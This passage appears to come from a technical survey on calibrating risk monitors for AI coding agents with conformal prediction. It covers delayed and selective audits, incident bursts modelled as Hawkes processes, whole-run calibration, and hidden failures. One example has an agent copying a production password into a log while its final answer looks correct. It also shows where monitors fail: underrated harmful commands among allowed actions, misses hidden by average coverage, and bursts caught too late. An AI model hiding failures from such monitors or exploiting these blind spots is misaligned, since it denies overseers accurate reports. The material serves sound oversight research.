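This answers the objection for stable data, but the data from an agent drift over time. With β = 0.3 and κ = 0.5, the limit at 10,000 actions is about 315 excess misses. Suppose the miss count is on target when a model update raises the miss rate to 30%. If the calibration set adapts slowly, the method will run for more than 1,700 further actions and accumulate about 350 excess misses before it forces the interval to cover the full range. ACI would have widened its intervals much sooner. The paper leaves open how to keep sets informative under drift while enforcing the guarantee.

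### When audits arrive late

All of these updates require the team to learn the outcome of one action before it scores the next, a restriction Gibbs and Candès noted in 2021. This requirement is unrealistic for a coding agent, which may take hundreds of actions before an audit is finished.

El Halabi and Brandt study outcomes that arrive exactly τ steps late. In their version, the outcome of action t changes the level for action t + τ:

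αₜ₊τ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ).

This amounts to running τ separate copies of ACI in rotation. With a delay of 200 actions, one copy handles actions 1, 201, 401 and so on. If the intervals for actions 16 to 18 all miss, the first intervals to widen are those for actions 216 to 218, and each widens as if there had been only one miss. The bound on the long-run error is also τ times as large. With γ = 0.05 and 10,000 actions, it is 38 percentage points, which is useless for a 10% target.

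It is better to keep one margin and apply every correction as it arrives. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, bound the long-run error of this version by

1/(ηT) + (d + 1)/T

for nonconformity scores between 0 and 1 and delays of at most d actions. With η = 0.05, d = 200 and T = 10,000, this is 2.2 points. The delay now adds to the bound instead of multiplying it. The same result covers any loss between 0 and 1 that is 0 for the full range and 1 for the empty set, so the team can control a graded loss as well as the miss rate.

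Other methods also handle delayed outcomes with either separate copies or a single margin. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) uses separate copies. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) corrects a single margin as each outcome arrives and discards outcomes delayed beyond a set limit. The constants in its guarantee grow in proportion to that limit.

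None of these bounds ensures that an old outcome is informative about the present. El Halabi and Brandt compare the delay with the memory of the errors, which is the number of steps it takes for the correlation between errors to fall to 1/e (about 37%). In the earlier two-state scorer example, the correlation between states is multiplied by 0.8 with each action, so the memory is about 4.5 actions. After a delay of two actions, 64% of the correlation remains. After 200 actions, almost none remains, and the audit can help only with slow drift.

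In simulations with delays of up to 40 steps, the ratio of delay to memory largely explained the interval scores when each error was a multiple of the previous one plus noise. It explained them much less well when the errors switched between regimes, a case closer to the two-state scorer. The team can therefore use the ratio only as a rough guide.

Reviewers may also be unable to keep every case open until its outcome is known. Wang and Simeone allow at most K open cases. In the simplest version, their method decides at random whether to follow each action, keeps a followed case open until its outcome arrives or the maximum delay passes, and gives the observed outcomes more weight to make up for the others. Their bound for this method is

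1/(ηT) + 6.44 × (d/T)^(K/(K+1)).

With 100,000 actions, a maximum delay of 200 and η = 0.05, the bound is about 29 percentage points with one open case and 3 points with six. Following every action would lower the bound to 0.2 points but could require 201 open cases. In experiments on tasks such as tumour segmentation and question answering, the method came close to its targets, and got there sooner with more capacity.

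### When reviewers see only escalated actions

A more serious problem arises if reviewers label only the actions that the monitor escalates. The updates then control the miss rate among those actions, not among all actions. *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) by design updates its threshold only after selected cases, which makes sense if no other cases matter. The team cares at least as much about the allowed actions, because a harmful command that the monitor underrated is likely to be among them.

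Suppose the monitor escalates 100 of 1,000 actions and allows 900. The intervals miss 10 of the escalated actions and 180 of the allowed ones. The true miss rate is 19%, but the team audits only the escalated actions, so it sees a miss rate of 10% and concludes that its intervals are on target.

When nobody audits an allowed command, the missing label doesn't show whether the interval missed. Research on partial feedback often studies an easier problem. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024), in *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, consider a system that learns the true label only if the prediction set contains it. For instance, a user can point out the right document only if the search returned it. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) extends this from independent data to arbitrary sequences. In both cases,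 a missing label shows that the set missed, which is all the information the ACI update needs.

The repair is to audit some allowed actions at random. If an action had probability p of being audited, the team divides its correction by p:

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + (η/p)(missₜ − α) if the team audits action t, and qₜ₊₁ = qₜ otherwise.

Inverse-probability weighting multiplies each correction by 1/p, and corrections happen only a fraction p of the time, so the average correction is the same as under a full audit. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) uses the same weights in the ACI update for a learner that receives expert labels only some of the time. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) also lets the user include prior knowledge while keeping long-run coverage.

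In the example, the team could audit every escalated action and a random 5% of the allowed ones. Of the 45 allowed actions it audits, about 9 will be misses. Each of these counts as 20, so the estimated miss rate is (10 + 9 × 20)/1,000 = 19%, which is the true rate. Without weights, the estimate would be 19 misses in 145 audits, or 13%. The weighted estimate matches the true rate only on average, and with so few audits its standard deviation is almost 6 percentage points.

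The weights also make the margin jump. With η = 0.05, one audited miss among the allowed actions raises the margin by 0.9, so the next interval is probably the full range. If there are no more misses, the margin takes about 180 actions on average to return to its old value. Reducing η to 0.0025 limits the jump to 0.045 but makes the margin adapt more slowly.

The long-run bound shows the same trade-off. If every action has the same audit probability p, Wang and Simeone bound the gap between the expected miss rate and the target by 1/(ηT) + 1/(pT). With p = 0.05 and 10,000 actions, the bound is 0.4 percentage points for η = 0.05 and 4.2 points for η = 0.0025. The realised miss rate also depends on which actions the team audits. If about 10% of the intervals miss, this random selection adds a standard deviation of roughly 1.3 points.

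Some audits are unnecessary for updating the margin. Wang and Simeone point out that a full range cannot miss and an empty set always does, so the method can apply the ordinary correction in those cases without waiting for a label. The team may still want to know the severity for other reasons.

The audit probability can differ between actions, as long as the team sets it before learning the outcome and never sets it to zero. If 80% of the 900 allowed actions are file reads and 20% are shell commands, auditing 2% of the reads and 20% of the commands takes about 50 audits. Auditing 5% of all actions would take 45 but cover only a quarter as many commands. However, with the 2% rate, a single audited miss on a file read counts as 50 misses, and the guarantee weakens as the smallest audit probability falls.

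If a reviewer blocks an escalated command, its actual outcome never occurs, and no weighting can recover it. The recorded severity is the reviewer's estimate of what would have happened. The team can accept such estimates as labels, in which case the guarantee is about agreement with its reviewers, or it can leave out blocked actions and apply the guarantee only to actions that ran.

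## Coverage during bursts of incidents

A burst is a short period in which incidents are much more frequent than usual. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) counts a burst in its simulations whenever at least three incidents fall within one unit of time. The team might use ten minutes as its unit. Either rule identifies a burst only in hindsight, because nobody knows at the first incident whether two more will follow. Feedback updates are too slow to help, since a burst of a few minutes is over long before its audits arrive.

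### Self-excitation and hidden states

Bursts can arise through self-excitation, in which one incident raises the rate of later ones. For example, a coding agent might misread a failing test and edit the wrong file, and the confusing output might then lead it to another wrong diagnosis. Bursts can also come from a hidden change of state, in which the incidents don't affect each other but share an unseen cause, such as the agent moving into a part of the codebase that it doesn't understand.

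The cause of a burst matters when the team intervenes. Undoing the wrong edit and removing it from the agent's context should end a self-excited burst, but it won't make an unfamiliar codebase easier to work in. The cause matters less for setting the width of an interval, because a recent incident predicts further incidents in both cases.

It may not be possible to tell from a log alone which mechanism produced a burst. Suppose a task alternates between easy and hard stretches, and stays in its current state with probability 0.9 from one action to the next. The agent fails on 1% of actions in easy stretches and 5% in hard ones, and no failure causes another. The average failure rate is 3%, but it is 4.1% right after a failure, because the agent is then probably in a hard stretch. The rate returns to 3% over the next several actions. A self-exciting process can produce the same pattern.

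The team could get better evidence by planting a harmless failure in randomly chosen sandbox runs and comparing later failure rates in runs with and without it. Yan and colleagues cite a similar experiment on language models, in which wrong earlier steps in a model's context lowered its accuracy on later steps. The effect appeared across model sizes but not in the tested variants that reason before they answer.

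### The Hawkes intensity

The standard model of self-excitation is the Hawkes process. Its intensity λ(t) is the expected number of incidents per minute at time t, given all earlier incidents. If the effect of each incident decays exponentially, the intensity is

λ(t) = μ + the sum over all earlier incidents i of αβ e^(−β(t − tᵢ)).

Here μ is the baseline rate, tᵢ is the time of incident i, α is the average number of further incidents each one triggers directly, and β sets how quickly the effect fades. With μ = 0.01, α = 0.5 and β = 0.5, a single incident changes the rate as follows.

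| Time | Incidents per minute |
|---|---|
| Before the incident | 0.010 |
| Just after it | 0.260 |
| 2 minutes later | 0.102 |
| 5 minutes later | 0.031 |
| 10 minutes later | 0.012 |

If a second incident happens two minutes after the first, the rate rises from 0.102 to 0.352. The chance of another incident within ten minutes of the first is 45%, compared with about 10% in a ten-minute period with no recent incident.

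With α = 0.5, each baseline incident triggers an average of 0.5 others, which trigger 0.25 more, and so on. The average cluster therefore contains 1/(1 − α) = 2 incidents, and the long-run rate is 0.02 incidents per minute. About 21% of clusters contain three or more incidents, and at least one such cluster starts in about 12% of hour-long runs. If incidents were independent and had the same long-run rate, the chance of three within ten minutes during that hour would be about 2%. If α is above 1, a cluster may never die out.

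When there are several types of incident, each pair of types has its own α. Yan and colleagues distinguish action errors, such as an invalid tool call, from state errors, which are false claims about the project or its environment. Errors of one type can raise the rate of the other, which they call cross-excitation.

### Do agent incidents cluster?

Yan and colleagues looked for clustering in two archived datasets. For each, they fitted a model that uses the incident history and a baseline that uses the same information without the history. They compared the two models' log likelihoods on held-out data. A gain of one nat means the history model gave the held-out record e times (about 2.7 times) as much probability as the baseline did.

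AgentLogs contains traces of coding agents working on GitHub. Yan and colleagues kept 163 sessions from five repositories, fitted the models on 85 and tested them on the other 78, which contained 52 incidents. The baseline rate could vary with the repository, the language model and the age of the session. Incident history improved the prediction of incident times by 10.0 nats (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6) and of times and types together by 15.3 nats (6.1 to 25.2). The timing gain, spread evenly over the 52 incidents, amounts to about 21% more probability for each.

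In one session, the agent tried to read a script from the wrong path at 5.3 minutes, even though an earlier search had found the right one. At 8.4 minutes, it reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already seen that step in the source code. The history model tracks past errors on four timescales, from 0.8 to 3.2 minutes. By the time of the second error, the first error's effect had decayed to 2% of its original size on the shortest timescale and 39% on the longest. This sequence does not show that the first error caused the second.

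ODCV-Bench tests agents on tasks whose objectives conflict with their constraints. Its 950 runs, by 12 models, contain 9,017 scored decisions, of which 270 included a failure such as a missing argument or an unknown tool. Individual steps have no timestamps, so the risk model measures history in decisions. It gained 4.2 nats per 1,000 decisions (90% interval 1.9 to 7.0) over a baseline that already accounted for the agent's model, the scenario, the prompt and the decision's position in the run.

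A failure sharply but briefly raises the fitted chance of another failure. For a decision with one tool call and a baseline failure chance of 3%, the fitted chance is about 10% right after a failure, 7% one decision later and 5% the decision after that. By the fifth decision after the failure, it is below 4%. These figures come from a descriptive fit to all the data and have no uncertainty intervals.

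Yan and colleagues call both analyses exploratory. The AgentLogs sessions are a selected sample, because the researchers excluded any session with an action or claim they could not resolve. The labels are provisional, and some rely on evidence that appeared only later in the session. The bootstrap intervals do not account for uncertainty in the labels or fitted coefficients, or for the earlier search over models and data splits.

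The AgentLogs test set also contains few clusters of incidents. Only 8 of its 78 sessions had more than one incident, and only 23 incidents followed an earlier one. On a previous split with 26 test sessions and 20 incidents, the timing gain was 1.9 nats (95% interval −2.1 to 6.5) and the combined gain was 5.8 nats, with an interval that also included zero. On the larger test set, using history slightly worsened the combined prediction in one of the five repositories.

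The results make it plausible that recent incidents help predict new ones, but they don't establish self-excitation. Yan and colleagues note that hidden task difficulty, missing records and changes in how often the agent acts can also produce clustering. Coverage also depends on the scorer's errors, which can't be measured here because the data contain no risk scores. A monitor that reads the agent's history might already raise its scores after a failed call, so its errors need not grow during a burst.

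### How average coverage hides a burst

Suppose bursts make up 5% of the coding agent's actions. The intervals contain 94% of audited severities in calm periods but only 14% in bursts. Average coverage is still on target:

0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.90.

The intervals miss the severity of 1,000 out of 10,000 actions, 570 in calm periods and 430 in bursts. Bursts contain 5% of the actions but 43% of the misses. In a burst of 20 actions, about 17 severities fall outside their intervals.

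Split conformal prediction can easily produce this result because errors from bursts are too few to have much effect on the threshold q. It can miss rare harmful actions for the same reason. Even with no coverage during bursts, coverage of 94.8% in calm periods would bring the average to 90%. The small losses that Barber and Pananjady prove for dependent data are losses in this average, so they don't rule out such a failure.

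The team can check for the problem by measuring coverage separately for actions that occur soon after a failed tool call, such as within ten minutes. It should choose this cutoff before looking at the misses. It should also count the separate bursts in the data, because 100 audited actions from two bursts are much weaker evidence than 100 from fifty bursts.

### Scaling errors by the predicted incident rate

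One remedy is to divide each error by a scale σ that grows with the predicted incident rate. Suppose the scorer's typical error, measured on separate data, is about 0.05 + λ(t), where λ(t) is the predicted rate from the Hawkes example above. Then σ is 0.06 when there has been no recent incident and 0.31 just after one. If the conformal threshold for the scaled errors is 2, the margin is 2σ, which rises from 0.12 to 0.62 after an incident and falls to about 0.16 five minutes later.

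Intervals become nearly useless just after an incident, when the team most needs information. For example, an action with a score of 0.30 gets the interval [0, 0.92].

This method can work within a single long log if the scaled errors are roughly stationary and the dependence between them fades as they get further apart in time. The earlier bounds on average coverage then apply to the scaled errors, even if the Hawkes model is wrong. But coverage during bursts depends on how closely σ follows the size of the errors. If errors grow tenfold in a burst and σ grows only fivefold, the intervals will still be too narrow.

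The Hawkes model also needs data on incidents as they happen. Yan and colleagues assume that a supervisor observes incidents promptly, but the coding team learns an action's severity days later. The team would have to use signals that appear in the log immediately, such as invalid tool calls and failed tests, which may be only loosely related to harm.

A scale based on past incidents cannot widen the margin before the first incident. In ODCV-Bench, 159 of the 270 failures were the first in their run, as were 29 of the 52 incidents in the AgentLogs test set. A Hawkes-based margin would have been at its baseline width for all of these.

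### Separate calibration for calm and burst states

The team can instead compute one threshold for calm periods and another for bursts. It must assign each action to one of these two states using only information available before the action's outcome. For example, it could label an action "burst" if the agent made an invalid tool call in the previous ten actions. If the actions within each state are exchangeable, coverage is at least 1 − α in both states.

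If 5% of actions are in bursts, the team needs about 180 random audits to find nine burst cases, the minimum for 90% coverage. But nine actions from one burst may all reflect the same misread file, which makes them a poor guide to the next burst. If different bursts are independent and alike, the team can pick one random action from each of nine bursts, and the guarantee holds for a random action from a tenth. A single log can provide these cases only if it contains many separate bursts.

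Late detection lowers coverage further. Suppose each burst lasts ten actions and the rule detects it only from the third action on. The first two actions get the calm margin, which covers at most 14% of them in the earlier example. Even with 90% coverage for the other eight, coverage over the whole burst is at most about 75%.

A compromise is to calibrate on all past cases but give more weight to those from the same state as the present. *Finite-Sample Conformal Risk Bounds for Joint Value-at-Risk and Expected-Shortfall Forecasting* (Ye, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) combines such weights with scaling to forecast large financial losses. The model predicts a loss that should be exceeded on only 2.5% of days, and the average loss on those days. The gap between the two predictions sets the scale, and conformal risk control determines what multiple of it to add to both.

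The method labels each day calm, normal or turbulent based on 107 economic series, using only data available at the end of the previous month. A calibration day's weight halves for every 250 days of age and triples if the day has the same label as the day being forecast. All the calibration days come from the past of the series being forecast, so the method doesn't need many independent sequences.

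During a burst, tripling the weight of matching cases would do little for the coding agent's coverage. With 5% of its actions in bursts, burst cases would still carry only about 14% of the total weight. The weighted threshold for a 90% target could then cover every calm case and only 27% of burst cases. With a large calibration set, guaranteeing 80% coverage of burst cases would require giving each one 19 times the weight of a calm case. The threshold would then depend heavily on a small number of bursts.

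Ye and colleagues tested their method on eight daily exchange rates. Losses exceeded the predicted threshold on 2.51% of days overall. They also compared two illustrative 300-day windows, each with 7.5 expected exceedances. The turbulent window had 7, close to the expected number, and the calm window had 3. The low count in the calm window may mean the threshold was too cautious there, but if the days were independent, three or fewer would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

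The new method had a forecast score of 0.431, where lower is better, against 0.439 for the weighted method of Barber and colleagues. The difference was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.081). The improvement was 0.5% in calm periods, 1.8% in normal ones and 4.4% in turbulent ones. Without the state-based weights, the new method scored 0.436, so the weights account for about 0.005 of the 0.008 difference.

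The paper's bound on extra risk has two parts. One grows with the share of calibration weight on days in the wrong state and with the difference between states. The other allows for dependence among the calibration days. The version that this bound covers uses only one calibration day in twenty to keep the second part small, and it scored 0.437. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the bound becomes uninformative if dependence fades slowly, and that wrong state labels can put the weight on the wrong days.

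The paper reports an average loss of 0.050, which is inconsistent with its listed settings. Under those settings, the loss is at most 0.1 on days when the threshold is exceeded and zero on all other days. The threshold was exceeded on 2.51% of days, so the average loss can be at most about 0.0025. The reported figure must use a different scale or be wrong, so it is not good evidence that the method controls risk at its target.

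### Predicting the next incident

Conformal prediction can also be applied directly to the incidents. *Distribution-Free Conformal Joint Prediction Regions for Neural Marked Temporal Point Processes* (Dheur, Bosser and colleagues, 2024) constructs a region for the time and type of the next event. For the coding agent, the region might contain an action error within the next four minutes or a state error within the next nine.

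A simple way to get 90% coverage is to combine a 95% region for the time with a 95% set for the type. The result often includes unlikely combinations, such as an action error after nine minutes in the example. A joint region avoids many of these combinations.

1. Train a model on one group of event sequences. Given a history, it predicts a joint density for the time and type of the next event.
2. In each calibration sequence, hide the last event. Add up the predicted probability of all outcomes with a higher density than the one that occurred. This total is the nonconformity score.
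3. Find the threshold q from these scores, as in split conformal prediction.
4. For a new sequence, add outcomes to the region in order of decreasing density until their total predicted probability reaches q.

If the model were perfect, q would be close to 0.90. If it is overconfident, q might be 0.97, which makes the region larger.

The guarantee allows events within a sequence to depend on each other in any way, but it requires many exchangeable sequences because each one contributes a single calibration case. The team could treat each run as a sequence, but a run without incidents has no last event to hide, and 49 of the 78 AgentLogs test sessions had no incidents. The guarantee also covers only the last event of a new sequence, while the next incident in a live run may come in the middle of a burst, where the gaps between incidents can have a different distribution.

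Even for last events, coverage is an average over histories, so the regions could cover nearly all incidents after a quiet history but few after a recent burst. Dheur and colleagues therefore also evaluate approximate forms of coverage given the history, known as conditional coverage.

### Risk control with few sequences

A team with few recorded sequences may not want to reserve some of them for calibration. *Cross-Validation Conformal Risk Control* (Cohen, Park and colleagues, 2024) uses every sequence for both training and calibration. The method divides the data into K groups and trains K models, each without one of the groups. It calculates each case's loss using the model trained without that case's group, then chooses a threshold from these losses plus an imaginary group with the worst possible loss. The prediction set for a new case includes every outcome that meets this threshold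 under at least one of the K models.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected loss stays below the target α if the data are exchangeable, the loss never rises as the prediction set grows, and the number of training runs, K, is at least B/α − 1 for losses between 0 and B. The fitted models must also not depend on the order of the training cases. K training runs would take a lot of compute for a language-model guard but would be practical for a small model of incident times.

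One experiment used simulated Hawkes processes with a baseline rate of 0.2. Each event triggered an average of 0.8 others, half through a slowly fading effect and half through one that faded 20 times as fast. The long-run rate was therefore 0.2/(1 − 0.8) = 1, and earlier events triggered 80% of all events. After observing 60 events, a neural network predicted the times of the next six, with wider prediction intervals for later events. The target allowed an average of one event in six to fall outside its interval.

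Both ordinary conformal risk control and the cross-validated version met the target. Leaving out one sequence at a time gave narrower intervals on average than a single split. Strong self-excitation within a sequence did not invalidate the guarantee, because every data point was a separate simulated sequence. The experiment does not show that the method could be calibrated on one long sequence. Because the target is an average, the method would still meet it if the intervals missed all six events in one sequence out of six and none in the others.

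### Anomaly tests for event sequences

The team may also want to know whether a finished run had an unusual pattern of events. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Event Sequences* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that computes one p-value for a whole sequence. The method trains a model of event rates on normal sequences, then uses it to rescale time so that periods with a high predicted rate become longer. In the Hawkes example, the ten minutes after an incident would count as 0.6 units of rescaled time, compared with 0.1 for ten quiet minutes.

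If the model is right, the rescaled events form a Poisson process with a rate of one, in which events are independent. Their positions are uniformly distributed over the rescaled period, and the gaps between them are exponentially distributed. The CADES method measures how far a sequence deviates from each of these patterns. It compares both measures with those of held-out normal sequences and checks for unusually high or low values. An unusually low value can mean the events are too evenly spaced.

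The final p-value is twice the smaller of the two, which corrects for running two tests. If the new sequence is normal and comes from the same distribution as the calibration sequences, the chance of a false alarm is at most the chosen level. Because each test is two-sided, the smallest possible final p-value with n calibration sequences is 4/(n + 1). At a 5% false alarm rate, the test therefore needs at least 79 normal runs for calibration before it can flag anything, in addition to the runs used for training.

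Zhang and colleagues tested CADES on server logs and earthquake records. Its average false alarm rate stayed within the target on both, while two earlier methods often exceeded it on the server logs. On three earthquake datasets, CADES at the 5% level detected 95%, 100% and 98% of anomalous sequences, compared with 74%, 100% and 69% for one of the earlier methods.

The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed anomalies. CADES might miss a harmful burst if similar bursts were common in the normal runs, because they would be likely under the fitted model. To prevent this, the team would have to audit the runs and remove those with harmful bursts from the training and calibration data. Most runs may also have too few incidents for the test to be useful. The team could apply it to the times and types of all tool calls instead, but an unusual pattern of calls is not necessarily harmful.

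## Calibrating whole agent runs instead of single actions

The cross-validated method of Cohen and colleagues kept its guarantee on strongly self-exciting sequences because each sequence counted as one data point. The coding team can likewise treat each of its agent's runs as one data point, with one risk score and one audited outcome, and calibrate on those pairs.

### The argument and its price

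The argument has three premises.

1. The n audited runs and the next run are exchangeable.
2. The team computes a run's score from that run alone, using a rule it fixed before it looked at the calibration runs.
3. The audit judges every run by the same standard, so a run's outcome also depends on that run alone.

If these premises hold, the n + 1 pairs of score and outcome are also exchangeable, because reordering the runs only reorders the pairs. The usual interval then contains the new run's outcome with probability at least 1 − α. None of the premises concerns the actions inside a run, so the guarantee holds even if one misread file causes thirty bad edits or errors come in bursts.

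The drawback is that n now counts runs, so a team that has audited 1,000 actions in 20 runs has only 20 cases. That is enough for a 90% interval, which needs at least nine, but the margin is then the second-largest of the 20 errors. A 99% interval needs at least 99 runs, which at 50 actions per run means auditing 4,950 actions if reviewers have to check every step.

The guarantee also weights short and long runs equally. Suppose 90% of runs have 10 actions and 10% have 200. The long runs contain 69% of all actions, yet a 90% interval could miss the outcome of every long run. The team can calibrate short and long runs separately, but each group then needs at least nine runs.

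### Combining step scores

*ToolChain-CRC* combines the risk scores s₁, …, s_T of a run's T steps into

run score = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − s_T).

If each step score were the true probability that the step fails, and failures were independent, this would be the probability that at least one step fails.

The score grows quickly with run length. Fifty steps that each score 0.02 combine to about 0.64. A five-step run with one action at 0.60 and four at 0.02 gets 0.63, although most reviewers would worry more about the short run. The constants in SafeHarness make this effect stronger. Ten "safe" calls at 0.15 combine to 0.80, while four safe calls and one "uncertain" call combine to 0.77.

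Perfectly calibrated step scores do not determine the chance that a run fails. Suppose each of 50 steps fails in 2% of runs. If the steps fail independently, about 64% of runs fail. If all the failures fall in the same runs, only 2% of runs fail, and if no two failures share a run, every run fails. Lin and colleagues also use a counterexample to show that calibrated steps do not imply calibrated runs.

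Conformal calibration corrects the scale of the run score but not how it ranks runs. If harmless runs typically score 0.64, the team can set its threshold above that. But no threshold can accept long harmless runs and hold short dangerous ones with the same score. A weighted average of the step scores, which *ToolChain-CRC* also allows, has the opposite fault, because one risky action may barely raise the score of a long run. With equal weights, one action at 0.85 among 49 at 0.02 gives a run score of 0.04.

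The paper applies the same product formula to the audit results. Three actions that each have a severity of 1/3 give the run a severity of 0.70, slightly more than one action with a severity of 2/3. A team that disagrees with that ordering can use the largest severity in the run instead, and the guarantee still holds.

### Limiting accepted failures

The rule accepts a run if its score is at most λ and holds it otherwise. The loss is the run's audited severity if accepted and 0 if held. The team picks the largest λ that meets the condition of conformal risk control, with runs in place of actions, so the expected loss on the next run is at most α. With 99 calibration runs, yes-or-no labels and a target of 8%, the rule can accept at most seven of the failed runs, because the imaginary worst case counts as an eighth. The team may choose a stricter threshold, even after looking at the calibration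 runs, because holding more runs never raises the loss.

The bound limits accepted failures as a share of all runs, not of accepted runs. A rule that accepts 10 runs out of 100 meets the 8% target even if 8 of those 10 fail.

### Failures that the final answer hides

The coding agent might fix the login test after copying a production password into a log file. A reviewer who checks only the final code would see nothing wrong. *ToolChain-CRC* proves that limiting visible failures is not enough, using a simple identity:

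P(accepted and failed anywhere) = P(accepted and visibly wrong) + P(accepted, looks right, but failed earlier).

Suppose the team accepts 900 of 1,000 runs. Twenty of the accepted runs end in a wrong answer, and another 60 look right but contain an earlier failure. If the team checks only final answers, it will estimate the risk at 2% of all 1,000 runs, when the true figure is 8%.

Under exchangeability, the guarantee does not require the risk score to take earlier steps into account, although the paper concludes that it must. If auditors record failures at every step, the team can calibrate a score based only on the final answer against those records and still get a valid bound. The rule would probably hold many more runs, because the score would not distinguish runs with hidden failures from the others. The guarantee is about the wrong quantity only if the auditors check only the final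 answer.

### Weighting runs under drift

To handle drift, the method gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble the current ones. It describes each run by features such as the request, the retrieved evidence and the tool calls. A calibration run at distance d from the current runs gets a weight proportional to e^(−d/h), where h controls how fast the weight falls with distance.

Let m be the number of candidate thresholds and N the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted runs that would be as informative. If the weighted average loss is at most

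α − √(ln(m/δ)/(2N)),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the expected loss on current runs is at most α + L·W. Here W is the distance between the weighted calibration runs and the current runs, and L limits how fast risk can change with that distance. The team knows neither number and has to estimate both.

The estimates can be too large to be useful. In one stress test, the effective sample size was about 705, and the estimated margin for drift and sampling error had a median of 67.5%, more than eight times the 8% target. Only 0.3% of runs were accepted failures, but the rule intervened in 97.7% of all runs. In another test, the effective sample size averaged 321. At that size, with δ = 0.05 and as few as four candidate thresholds, the square-root term exceeds 8%, so no threshold could satisfy the theorem's condition.

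The features also have to capture whatever has changed. If a new tool fails in a way that no feature reflects, the distance stays small even though the risk has risen.

### What the experiments found

In each experiment, an agent retrieves a passage, sometimes calls a tool and then answers. Partway through, retrieval gets worse, and in some tests the tools do too. The table gives accepted failures after this change as a share of all runs, with the intervention rate in parentheses. The target was 8%.

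| Experiment | Final answer only | Run score | Run score with drift weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-chain simulation | 10.4% (57%) | 1.3% (64%) | 0.6% (68%) |
| Simulated stress test | 10.4% (75%) | 0.4% (81%) | 0.3% (85%) |
| Retrieval on public questions | 31.7% (45%) | 0.0% (68%) | 0.0% (69%) |
| Question-answering agent | 12.2% (59%) | 1.0% (55%) | 1.0% (58%) |
| Live agent loop | 35.5% (56%) | 22.9% | 5.5% (86%) |

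The question-answering experiment gives the clearest evidence for scoring whole runs, because the run score let through far fewer failures with slightly fewer interventions. In the other experiments, part of the improvement came from intervening more often. Drift weights made little difference except in the live loop, where the unweighted run score missed the target by a wide margin. Over 20 repetitions of the first simulation, accepted failures averaged 11.0%, 2.4% and 1.9%, so the single result of 0.6% was better than usual.

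The live loop also shows that the target can be a poor guide to how often accepted runs fail. After the change, the weighted rule accepted 13.6% of runs, and accepted failures were 5.5% of all runs, so about 40% of the runs it accepted were failures. This was still better than the final-answer rule, for which about 81% of accepted runs were failures. The test was severe, with retrieval failing in 91% of tasks.

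None of these experiments used production traffic or paid language models. The live loop retrieved real passages but used deterministic tools, and automatic checks supplied the failure labels.

### Splitting the error budget across steps

The team may want an interval for every action, with at most a 10% chance that at least one interval in the run misses. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed miss rate equally among the steps, so each step in a 50-step run gets 0.2%. If every interval meets its 0.2% rate, the chance of at least one miss is at most 10%, however the errors depend on each other.

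A miss rate of 0.2% requires at least 499 calibration cases. If the team calibrates each position in the run separately, it needs 499 audited runs that reach step 50, or almost 25,000 audited actions. With exactly 499 runs, each position's margin is the largest error recorded there. The result may also be far too cautious, because if the misses always happened together, the chance of a miss anywhere in the run would be 0.2% instead of 10%.

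*PASC* (2026), a method for language-processing pipelines with several stages, avoids the split by calibrating on the largest nonconformity score in each run. If the largest error in a new run is at most q, so are all the others, so the single threshold q covers every step jointly. Nine calibration runs are enough for a 90% target. But because the steps share a threshold, large errors on deployment scripts also widen the intervals for file reads, unless the team first divides each error by the usual size for that kind of step.

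The largest-score method needs the scores of all steps on the same runs. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) studies pipelines where those scores may be unavailable, for instance because different vendors supply the stages. In the experiments, a language model classified network traffic into five categories, and a second stage identified the variant of the attack. With an allowed error of 5% for each stage, both prediction sets contained the true label in 92.7% of runs on average, across six models and two datasets. One of the 12 combinations fell short of the 90% target, at 89.4%.

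Li distinguishes a run's miss rate from its escalation rate. The miss rate is the probability that at least one of the run's prediction sets leaves out the true label. The escalation rate is the probability that the system passes the run to a human, for example because some set does not contain exactly one label. The system can observe escalations as they happen but needs an audit to find misses. A set containing only a wrong label produces a miss without an escalation, while a set containing the right label and a wrong one produces an escalation without a miss.

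The guarantee covers only the miss rate, and Li did not compute an escalation rate. Nearly every set in the experiments had either one label or none, with about 4% empty at each stage. The rule above would have escalated 4% to 8% of runs, close to the average miss rate of 7.3%. A less accurate classifier could return many sets with several labels, and its escalation rate could be much higher at the same miss rate.

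### Using overlap between misses

A two-step run's miss rate is exactly p₁ + p₂ − q₁₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the steps' miss rates and q₁₂ is the probability that both miss. In Li's data, the correlation between misses averaged 0.58 on one dataset and about 0.01 on the other. Using different models for the two steps left the correlation almost unchanged, while pairing the steps' results at random removed it. The correlation probably arises because some inputs are hard for every model at both steps.

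With more than two steps, subtracting every pairwise overlap can make the bound too low. Suppose three steps each miss 4% of the time and each pair misses together 3% of the time. The miss rates add up to 12%. Subtracting all three overlaps leaves 3%, but the chance that at least one step misses can't be lower than the 4% for a single step. A valid bound subtracts only overlaps that connect the steps without forming a loop, such as those between steps 1 and 2 and between steps 2 and 3, which gives 6%. For 50 steps, the bound subtracts 49 overlaps.

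Estimating a rare overlap takes many audits. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one joint miss, the team must audit about 3/q₁₂ runs, or 3,000 if the overlap q₁₂ is 0.1%. If it can see both steps of every audited run, it can instead count the runs with a miss at either step and calculate an upper confidence limit on their rate. With audits of 397 and 109 runs for the two datasets, Li's limits averaged 12.4%, worse than the 10% that Bonferroni gives without an audit. With 3,500 and 1,376 runs, they averaged 8.6%.

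### Finding the step that went wrong

Calibrating on whole runs can also help locate the error in a failed run. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to find a stretch of consecutive steps that contains the decisive error with a chosen probability. The paper defines the decisive error as the earliest one from which the agent cannot recover.

One version of the method, right filtering, removes steps from the end of the run.

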